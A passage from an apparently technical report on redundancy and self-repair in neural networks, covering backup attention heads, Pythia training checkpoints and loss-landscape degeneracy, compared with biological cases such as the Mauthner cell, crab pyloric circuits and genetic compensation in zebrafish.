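A lower λ means the weights have more freedom. If two weights matter only through their sum, V(ε) is proportional to √ε and λ is ½. If each weight has its own target, V(ε) is proportional to ε and λ is 1. When ε becomes 100 times smaller, the volume shrinks 10-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second, so very low-loss settings are more plentiful in the first.

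Some redundant units let a network change its weights without changing what it computes. If two neurons' activations always rise and fall together, for example, the network can shift output weight from one to the other. Bushnaq and colleagues identify this as a source of degeneracy, along with neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs.

However, an unused neuron's weights can also vary without affecting the output, so the theory might favour a compact circuit surrounded by unused neurons just as much as a redundant one. It also doesn't determine where training will stop along a line of equivalent solutions. The pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same loss, but only the second keeps half its output when the first unit is removed.

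The theory is also difficult to apply to real networks, because its predictions apply directly only at the lowest possible loss and its formulas assume unlimited data. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a version that counts slightly different functions as the same, but they leave open how large a difference to allow. For now, degeneracy explains why many redundant solutions are available, but it only weakly explains why training would choose one.

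### What training checkpoints show

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that the number of units carrying a behaviour usually falls after the network has learned it, so gradient descent does not simply share a task among units and leave it shared. They studied how Pythia models choose verbs that agree with their subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", in one training run of Pythia-1b and ten runs of Pythia-410m.

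The models learned the task within the first 2,000 of 143,000 steps. By then the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and it was still 91.7% at the end. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject's position and counted how many of the top-ranked neurons they needed to pass two tests. Mean ablation of those neurons had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb form. Copying in their values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number had to shift the preference at least halfway towards the other form.

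The count tended to fall and then level off about halfway through training, but the decline was uneven. In Pythia-1b, the count fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, then rose to 41 at step 50,000. By the end of training, averaging out a hand-selected circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head removed 78% of the preference. The reduction resembles the product example, where larger contributions outgrow smaller ones, but Yao and colleagues tested no explanation for it. They suggest that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one.

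In two of the ten smaller models, the count rose sharply again late in training, at about steps 83,000 and 123,000. Loss spiked in both models at the same points. This might be a natural form of dropout, in which damage is followed by a more widely shared circuit. But the spikes may only have disrupted the circuit, and a higher count doesn't show that the model can better withstand removing a unit.

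Early in the training of Pythia-1b, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the verb. From step 18,000, a head in layer 13 became the main one doing this, and one of the two original heads continued to do it more weakly. This suggests that some backups may be former primary heads. The original heads are in a later layer than the new one, so they could respond if it failed, though Yao and colleagues did not test this.

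Heads also exchange roles in other tasks. Tigges and colleagues followed four tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens across model sizes, and copy-suppressing heads appeared on a similar timescale. Individual heads later weakened or lost their roles while performance held steady. The circuits also changed considerably in size, sometimes while the overall method of solving the task stayed the same.

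Neither study measured backup. Both selected units by their estimated importance in the undamaged model, which overlooks idle backups. A circuit that shrinks by these counts could therefore still be gaining backups.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked self-repair over time, but only during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). As a model was trained on the name-completion task, self-repair after the removal of one name mover increased steadily and then changed abruptly. The paper suggests that dropout and a general strengthening of the circuit increased the number of backup heads, but calls for further investigation. Fine-tuning could also have increased the name mover's own contribution. If the network had always restored the same fraction of that contribution, self-repair measured in logits would have risen without any new backup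 heads.

There is therefore little direct evidence of how backups arise. None of these studies repeats a full backup test throughout pretraining or compares self-repair in language models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

### Recovery from imperfect inputs

A backup may look useless only because researchers test it on clean prompts where the primary unit works well. The primary may respond weakly when ordinary text contains misspellings, missing words or unusual phrasing. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text, which fits this explanation.

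A simple calculation shows how training on such text could produce a backup. Suppose an output should equal 1, and a primary unit supplies s, which varies between 0.6 and 1 from text to text. A later unit that receives s as input minimises the error by adding 1 − s, which is between 0 and 0.4 during training. If a researcher ablates the primary, s becomes zero and the same rule makes the later unit add 1, restoring the whole output. Unlike the dropout derivation, this gives a conditional backup, which adds more as the primary supplies less. A real unit might not follow this rule so far outside its training range, which could be one reason why repair is usually partial.

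Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied recovery from damaged inputs. They trained attention-only transformers with four and ten layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only uncorrupted sequences. When they then replaced 40% of the numbers with wrong ones, the larger model still predicted the right continuation in half the cases.

Training on clean data can produce tolerance of damaged inputs, but this tolerance is weak evidence that a network has redundant circuits. A number sequence is redundant because many pairs of neighbouring numbers reveal the same step, so a network could recover by using the intact pairs without any backup units. Both transformers were also trained with a dropout rate of 0.1, which disrupted their internal activations even though their inputs were clean.

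Garg and Beck also replaced the attention patterns of four, six or all eight heads in a single layer with uniform attention. Averaged over layers, accuracy on corrupted inputs changed little. Recovery in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on particular heads in one layer, although the average could hide a layer that matters more than the rest.

Including corrupted inputs in training greatly increased tolerance of them. After fine-tuning on sequences with half the numbers replaced, the larger model reached 50% accuracy with 90% of the numbers wrong, and its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed (0.997 compared with 0.999). Fine-tuning with 90% of the numbers replaced reduced clean accuracy to 0.600. Garg and Beck did not report whether the fine-tuned models also withstood the removal of heads better, which would link recovery from damaged inputs to self-repair.

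### An experiment to separate the explanations

A more decisive experiment would train many copies of a small language model on the same text from the same starting weights, changing one condition at a time. Researchers could make most of these changes with the artificial clamps that Singh and colleagues hold in place throughout training.

| Change to training | Explanation it tests | Predicted result |
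|---|---|---|
| Keep only one head per layer active | Shared credit | Slower learning and no voting within a layer |
| Vary the dropout rate, starting from zero | Dropout | More even voting at higher rates |
| Silence random heads for a few hundred steps at a time | Natural dropout | Substitutes that grow during the damage and remain afterwards |
| Hold opposing heads at their average output | Useful opposition | Overconfident predictions and less self-repair |
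| Corrupt a larger share of the text | Recovery from imperfect inputs | Later units that respond more strongly when a primary weakens |

The researchers would identify the primary heads again at each checkpoint, because heads change roles during training. They could then apply the growth score of Gong and colleagues. To detect counterweights too, they would have to weaken the primary heads in steps and record the outputs of later heads. Comparing models at equal loss would keep them from mistaking a difference in general ability for a difference in redundancy.

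The remaining two explanations are harder to test this way. Removing the residual connections would change too much else about the network. Loss-landscape degeneracy predicts a correlation, namely that among models with the same loss, more redundant ones have lower learning coefficients.

The timing of self-repair would provide a further test. In Pythia-160M, the suppressing head became active between steps 2,000 and 3,000 (roughly 4 to 6 billion tokens). If self-repair is mainly a by-product of suppression, it should appear in the same period and grow with the strength of that head. If it comes from damage during training, it should increase after loss spikes, even in models where researchers hold the opposing heads constant.

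## Degeneracy and backup in nervous systems and genes

Long before researchers ablated attention heads, biologists had found neurons that were sufficient to start a movement but whose destruction did not reliably stop it, and genes whose loss did surprisingly little harm. These cases make backups in artificial networks seem less strange. But an animal can cope with the loss of a part in several ways, and only some resemble self-repair in a language model.

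### Command neurons

Researchers once used the term "command neuron" for almost any neuron that evoked a behaviour when they stimulated it. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss objected that the term implies a role in normal behaviour, which stimulation alone can't establish. They proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they set three tests:

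1. Record how the neuron fires while a stimulus produces the behaviour.
2. Remove the neuron and check that the stimulus no longer produces the behaviour.
3. Make the neuron fire in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour follows.

The third test excludes extreme stimulation. A clamp at 6.5 times a neuron's largest recorded activation, as in WASD, would not count.

Kupfermann and Weiss used the term "command system" for a group of neurons that passes the tests of necessity and sufficiency together, although no single member does. A member is a command element if it produces part of the behaviour when it fires alone in its normal pattern, and a modulatory element if it produces nothing alone but changes what the other members produce. The six "an" neurons in Llama meet the necessity requirement for a command system on most prompts, but Shilov and colleagues did not use a clamp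 to test whether they are sufficient.

By 1990, over 145 publications had cited the definition of a command neuron, as Kupfermann and Weiss noted in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*, but few neurons have met it. In the worm *C. elegans*, many escape responses require a set of command neurons, but *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales* describes two escape pathways, one of which works without those neurons.

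Whether a neuron is sufficient can also depend on what happened just before the test. Evans, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The Complement of Projection Neurons Activated Determines the Type of Feeding Motor Program in Aplysia*, discuss a sea slug neuron that can trigger feeding movements, but only after repeated stimulation. The first responses are poorly defined and become more like feeding as the stimulation continues.

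*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* reports a clearer case in young zebrafish. Activating single cells of one type could make a fish hunt when no prey was present, and destroying cells of this type impaired natural hunting. The researchers call these cells a command system. They think any single neuron in a larger nervous system is unlikely to be necessary for a behaviour, because neurons there overlap in function.

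### The Mauthner cell

The most famous candidate in vertebrates is the Mauthner cell, which *Reticulospinal Systems for Tuning Motor Commands* describes as perhaps the prototype of a command neuron in the brainstem. Many fish have two of these giant cells, one on each side. Each cell's axon, the fibre that carries its output, crosses to the other side of the body and runs down the spinal cord. When one cell fires, the muscles on the opposite side contract almost simultaneously and bend the fish into a C shape, which starts its escape.

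A single impulse in one of the two cells usually triggers the escape, according to *Principles Governing Locomotion in Vertebrates*. In 1990, Nissanov and colleagues stimulated the cell directly in freely swimming goldfish. This produced the fast bend but not the full range of movements in natural escapes, so the cell seems sufficient for only part of the behaviour.

It is less clear whether the Mauthner cell is necessary for fast escapes. *The archerfish predictive C-start* lists several studies in which fish still made at least some equally fast and powerful escapes after researchers had destroyed the cell. In 1999, Liu and Fetcho traced some of these escapes in young zebrafish to two pairs of similar but smaller neurons in neighbouring segments of the brainstem. Killing the Mauthner cell alone slowed responses to a touch on the tail but not to one on the head. Killing all three kinds of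 neuron slowed both. The smaller neurons can therefore make up for the loss of the Mauthner cell when the head is touched, but not fully when the tail is touched.

Destroying spiral fibre neurons, which send input to the Mauthner cell, makes the quick escape less frequent, and activating them makes it more frequent.

In *Removing a single neuron in a vertebrate brain forever abolishes an essential behavior*, Hecker, Schulze and colleagues (2020) challenged the view that other neurons can replace the Mauthner cell. They found that its axon can survive long after the cell body has died and still drive fast escapes. When they removed the axon as well, the fast escapes it served never returned. Some earlier experimenters may therefore have mistaken a surviving Mauthner axon for a backup.

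Surviving axons are unlikely to explain every response. *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush* describes four fish in which researchers destroyed both Mauthner cell bodies and then crushed the spinal cord where it meets the brain. The crush should have cut off any surviving Mauthner axons. All four startled again between 61 and 253 days after the operation.

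Whether the Mauthner cell is necessary depends partly on which behaviour a researcher counts. *High Behavioral Variability Mediated by Altered Neuronal Excitability in auts2 Mutant Zebrafish* distinguishes quick escapes that use the cell from slower ones that don't. Fish species without Mauthner cells also startle, but often much later and without the C-shaped bend, according to *Development of the Acoustically Evoked Behavioral Response in Larval Plainfin Midshipman Fish*. If Hecker and colleagues are right, a fish without the cell can startle but can't make its fastest escapes.

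### Stimulating one cell in the cortex

Ledford (2007), in *The power of a single neuron*, reported two experiments suggesting that a single cell can have a detectable effect on behaviour even in the mammalian cortex, which has far more neurons than a fish's escape circuit. Only one of the experiments stimulated cells individually.

In that experiment, Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond to weak electrical stimulation of the brain area that processes touch from the whiskers. They then stimulated single neurons in that area, which induced a response in about 5% of trials on average, with large differences between cells. In the other experiment, Huber and colleagues used light to activate small groups of neurons in mice. The mice could learn to report the activation of about 60 neurons if each fired several times.

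A cell that changes behaviour in 5% of trials influences it but is far from controlling it. The rats had also learned to respond to artificial stimulation, so the result doesn't show what the neuron contributes to ordinary touch.

### Objections to "necessary and sufficient"

Some neuroscientists would abandon the terms "necessary" and "sufficient". Grace Lindsay's essay in The Transmitter, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, compares how biologists use them with their meaning in logic, where P is sufficient for Q only if Q holds whenever P does. Activating a brainstem structure can't be sufficient for a mouse's cries in this sense, because the mouse also needs working lungs and vocal cords.

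Lindsay's more serious objection is that researchers who activate one brain area rarely know the chemical state of the circuits it acts on. Chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how a circuit responds to its inputs, so a slightly different experiment could put those circuits in another state and lead to the opposite conclusion. Lindsay would still use stimulation and lesions, but as evidence for building a model of the whole process, including how interventions change it.

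According to Lindsay, Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara proposed the smaller change of replacing "necessary" and "sufficient" with "indispensable" and "inducing". "Inducing" suits a clamp experiment well because it means only that the intervention brought about the behaviour. "Indispensable" is less of an improvement because a part can be indispensable under some conditions but not others.

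Gomez-Marin doubts that such tests explain behaviour at all and recommends looking for principles of behaviour before dissecting its neural basis. He would also replace one-way causal chains with circular ones, in which behaviour and the nervous system affect each other.

The dose experiments in language models partly provide what Lindsay asks for. They show how a later unit responds across a range of interventions, which is more informative than showing only whether an earlier unit is necessary.

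### Degeneracy and duplication

In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally described degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or produce the same output. The genetic code is the standard example, since several three-letter DNA sequences can specify the same amino acid.

Duplication means having several copies of the same element. Two identical electric pumps can replace each other if one breaks, but a power cut stops both. An electric pump and a hand pump can also replace each other, and the hand pump still works during a power cut. Degenerate elements therefore protect against some failures that would disable every copy of a single design.

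Observing both pumps on a normal day would not reveal this difference. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), Paclet and Duprat argue that the same is true of nervous systems. Two elements that produce the same output in one condition could be duplicates or degenerate, and researchers have to change the conditions to find out which.

Paclet and Duprat use "redundancy" only for interchangeable elements, but Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, use it for what Edelman and Gally call degeneracy. In this report, "redundancy" covers both duplication and degeneracy.

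### Measuring redundancy and degeneracy

In 1999, Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Edelman proposed numerical measures of both properties, which Paclet and Duprat apply to the control of movement. The measures use mutual information, written I, which is the number of bits that one set of variables reveals about another. Mutual information can't distinguish cause from effect, so the method injects random variation into chosen units and measures how much information about it reaches the output. For n units, the two measures are

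R = Σ I(one unit; output) − I(all units; output)

D = Σ [ average I(k units; output) − (k/n) · I(all units; output) ].

The sum in R runs over the units, and the sum in D runs over group sizes k from 1 to n. R measures how far the total of the information each unit provides separately exceeds the information they provide together. D measures how far the information provided by groups of each size exceeds their proportional share of the total information.

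Suppose four switches control some lamps, and each lamp is on when an odd number of the switches wired to it are on. An experimenter sets one or more switches at random and leaves the others off. The table compares three ways of wiring the lamps, with information in bits.

| Wiring | One switch | Two switches (average) | Three switches | Four switches | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each switch has its own lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
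| All four switches control one lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Two lamps: one switch for the first, one for the second, two for both | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.83 |

When each switch controls its own lamp, nothing overlaps, and R and D are both zero. When all four switches control the same lamp, they are duplicates, and R is highest. In the mixed wiring, the switches overlap but don't all do the same thing, and D is highest.

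However, D isn't zero for the duplicates. It is half of R, compared with 92% of R for the mixed wiring. Degeneracy in the duplicates is therefore low only relative to R, although Paclet and Duprat describe it as low in a fully redundant system. With only two units, D is always half of R, so we can't use the two scores to tell whether a primary and its single backup are duplicates.

R can also be negative when one unit is a perfect backup for another. If an OR gate's two inputs are normally both 1, setting either one at random while the other stays at 1 doesn't affect the output, so each input alone provides no information. Setting both at random turns the output off a quarter of the time, which provides 0.81 bits. R is therefore −0.81, although either input can fully replace the other. As Paclet and Duprat note, this happens because R subtracts synergy (information available only from several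 units together) from overlap. To detect such a backup, researchers would have to measure it after removing the primary, as Gong and colleagues did in GPT-2.

### Twenty million versions of a crab circuit

The pyloric network, which produces a rhythm in the stomach of crabs and lobsters, is a well-known example of degeneracy. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) describes a pacemaker group in this network, made up of one neuron that sets the pace and two others electrically coupled to it. The group inhibits two other types of neuron, one of which inhibits the group in return.

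In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about twenty million versions of this circuit. They varied seven connection strengths and the internal properties of three classes of neuron, then checked each version against fifteen criteria taken from recordings of real animals. Roughly 400,000 versions, about 2%, met all fifteen. Connection strengths varied across these circuits by a factor of up to about 100. Mizusaki and O'Donnell cite measurements in which the properties of these neurons also differed two- to threefold between real animals with the same rhythm.

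Paclet and Duprat object that Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit in only one condition. The simulations show that many settings can produce the rhythm, but not whether those circuits would still behave alike in other conditions. Paclet and Duprat see a hint that the connections are not interchangeable, because one connection was consistently weak in the circuits that worked, while most of the others varied freely.

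Later experiments on animals provide some of the missing evidence. Bernard cites work by Haddad and Marder in which, as the temperature rose, the rhythm remained stable in some animals but not in others.

Powell and colleagues found a more controlled example in 2021, in a neighbouring circuit that drives the crab's gastric mill, the teeth in its stomach. Stimulating a particular neuron and applying a peptide start similar rhythms but recruit different neurons. A hormone affected the two rhythms differently, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. A signal from a sensory neuron, however, affected both rhythms in much the same way. Paclet and Duprat conclude that degeneracy always depends on the output and disturbance in question, much as solubility depends on the solvent.

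The pyloric simulations are evidence that different circuits can produce the same rhythm, but not that any one crab has a spare circuit. Their closest counterpart in machine learning is therefore a set of separately trained networks that do the same task with different weights, whereas backup requires alternative circuits within one network.

Differences between individuals also complicate ablation. Bernard imagines blocking one type of ion channel in several animals. Such a block might weaken the rhythm in one of the simulated pyloric circuits and do nothing in another that hardly uses the channel, so the average effect would describe neither circuit. Averaging the effect of an ablation over several trained networks could mislead in the same way.

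### Compensation for missing genes

Organisms can also lose whole genes with little visible effect. Bernard cites a study that systematically deleted genes in yeast. Some genes proved indispensable, but deletion often caused only subtle changes, possibly because the organism adjusts the activity of other genes.

In 2015, Rossi and colleagues showed that such an adjustment can depend on how researchers disable the gene. They studied *egfl7*, a gene active in zebrafish blood vessels. A temporary knockdown, which blocks the gene's RNA but leaves its DNA intact, caused severe vessel defects, but most fish with a mutation in the gene had no obvious defects. The mutants were also less sensitive to the knockdown than their normal siblings were, which suggests that the defects were not simply due to the knockdown being toxic.

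Several other genes were more active in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. Some of these genes, like *egfl7*, make proteins for the material around cells. When the researchers gave knockdown fish the products of these genes, the defects became less severe, so the genes can at least partly replace *egfl7*.

In 2019, El-Brolosy and colleagues investigated what triggers this response. A mutated gene often produces faulty RNA, which the cell breaks down. They found that this breakdown can increase the activity of genes with similar sequences. Mutants that produced no RNA from the gene showed no such increase, and some had worse defects. The increase in the other mutants was therefore a response to the faulty RNA, not to the absence of the protein.

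Mutations can also lead to slower adjustments during development. Mizusaki and O'Donnell discuss work by Antoine and colleagues on four genetic mouse models of autism. In one of them, excitatory signals onto certain neurons in the cortex fell to 35% of normal and inhibitory signals to 15%. Because inhibition weakened more than excitation, the neurons' overall response to stimulation stayed about the same. The arithmetic resembles the release of opposition in language models, but Antoine and colleagues suggest that the balance arose through gradual adjustment as the brain developed.

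Mizusaki and O'Donnell point out that if two altered components compensate for each other, restoring only one to its normal value could disturb a circuit that was working.

### Sufficient circuits in a simulated fly

The number of alternatives a researcher finds also depends on how closely an alternative must match the original. In *ApproxBrain* (2026), Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues examined a published simulation of fruit fly walking that has 4,604 neurons, with connections taken from a map of the fly's nerve cord. An earlier study had reduced it to 148 neurons: one that receives the walking command, 144 that drive muscles, and three in between.

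Mahdavi and colleagues kept the command and muscle neurons and tried different combinations of the neurons in between. They scored rhythmic output from 0 to 1 and measured how far the score fell below that of the full simulation. The table gives the average fall over 32 random variations of the model's parameters and identifies each neuron by its number in the simulation.

| Neurons kept in between | Average fall in the score |
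|---|---|
| None | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 1167 (the published set) | 0.017 |
| 277 and 617 | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 1221 | 0.912 |
| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 |
| 277, 617, 1167 and 86 | 0.0004 |

If the score may fall by at most 0.05 on average, the published circuit is the only passing circuit of its size that the researchers found. If it may fall by up to 0.10, at least three different circuits of 148 or 149 neurons pass, and neuron 86 can replace neuron 1167.

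In this model, neuron 1221 can't replace neuron 1167, even though it has the same cell type and is its counterpart on the other side of the body. Neuron 86, which has a different cell type, can mostly replace neuron 1167.

Neuron 1167 appears completely necessary when only neurons 277 and 617 accompany it, but losing neuron 1167 might do much less damage in the full simulation, where neuron 86 is also present. Which neurons make up the best circuit also depends on the behaviour chosen. The best circuits found for two tasks, producing a strong average rhythm and making enough muscle neurons oscillate, shared only 3 of the 11 in-between neurons used in either. These results come from a simulation, and Mahdavi and colleagues do not claim that a fly could walk with so few neurons.

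### How close the Hydra effect comes

The table compares self-repair of the Hydra kind with two biological cases.

| Question | Hydra effect | Fish escapes | Genetic compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon does the substitute act? | Within one forward pass | At the next threat, or months later after spinal injury | During development |
| What changes? | Activations only | Activity, and sometimes connections | The activity of related genes |
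| Do the substitutes differ from the original? | Same architecture, different weights | Smaller neurons, some of a related type | Different genes, often with similar sequences |
| Do they have other jobs? | Some probably do | Yes, they respond differently to other stimuli | Usually |
| Is there evidence of selection for backup? | No | Not from these experiments | Not from these experiments |

The two processes differ in mechanism as well as time scale. Calling both "compensation" hides this difference in mechanism. In an artificial network, a later layer responds to an ablation within the same forward pass, a single run from input to output, using the weights it already had. Nothing grows, and the network keeps no trace of the damage once the researcher lifts the ablation. The organisms, however, changed in response to the loss. The four fish that startled again after months had probably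 regrown connections, and the *egfl7* mutants had developed with altered gene activity.

Backup in animals is more like backup in neural networks when the animal already has another route to the same behavior. A worm with two escape pathways, or a fish whose smaller brainstem neurons also respond to a touch on the head, can still respond immediately after losing one route, without learning anything. But the experiments don't show whether the remaining neurons become more active after the loss, as a backup would, or were contributing all along. Researchers can answer this far more easily in a language model, where they can freeze any unit.

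Whether the substitutes in a language model are degenerate depends on what counts as a difference in structure. Paclet and Duprat discuss an example from Albantakis and colleagues, in which four inputs to a neuron count as redundant if each can make it fire on its own, and as degenerate if only some combinations can. The two cases differ only in the strength of the connections. Attention heads pose the same problem, because all the heads in a model share one design and differ only in their learned weights.

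Only four of the eight backup name movers in GPT-2 small behave much like the original name movers, so the eight are not simple copies. But nobody has given them a test like the one on the crab's gastric mill. Researchers could choose prompts on which the model does equally well with and without the original name movers, then misspell the names, add a third person or lengthen the sentence. The backups would be degenerate if the two versions of the model began to fail on different prompts, and closer to duplicates, at least for those changes, if they kept failing on the same ones.

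The biological comparison is weakest as an explanation of why backups exist. Bernard argues that degeneracy helps organisms survive unpredictable changes, which is plausible, but this doesn't show that natural selection favoured a part because it could serve as a spare. Selection can preserve a gene for its ordinary job, and the gene's ability to replace another may be a side effect. Selection would do little to preserve a spare that did nothing until a rare accident, since most individuals could lose it without harm. The natural-dropout conjecture about training faces a similar difficulty. In both cases, a backup is easier to explain if it also does useful work in the undamaged system.
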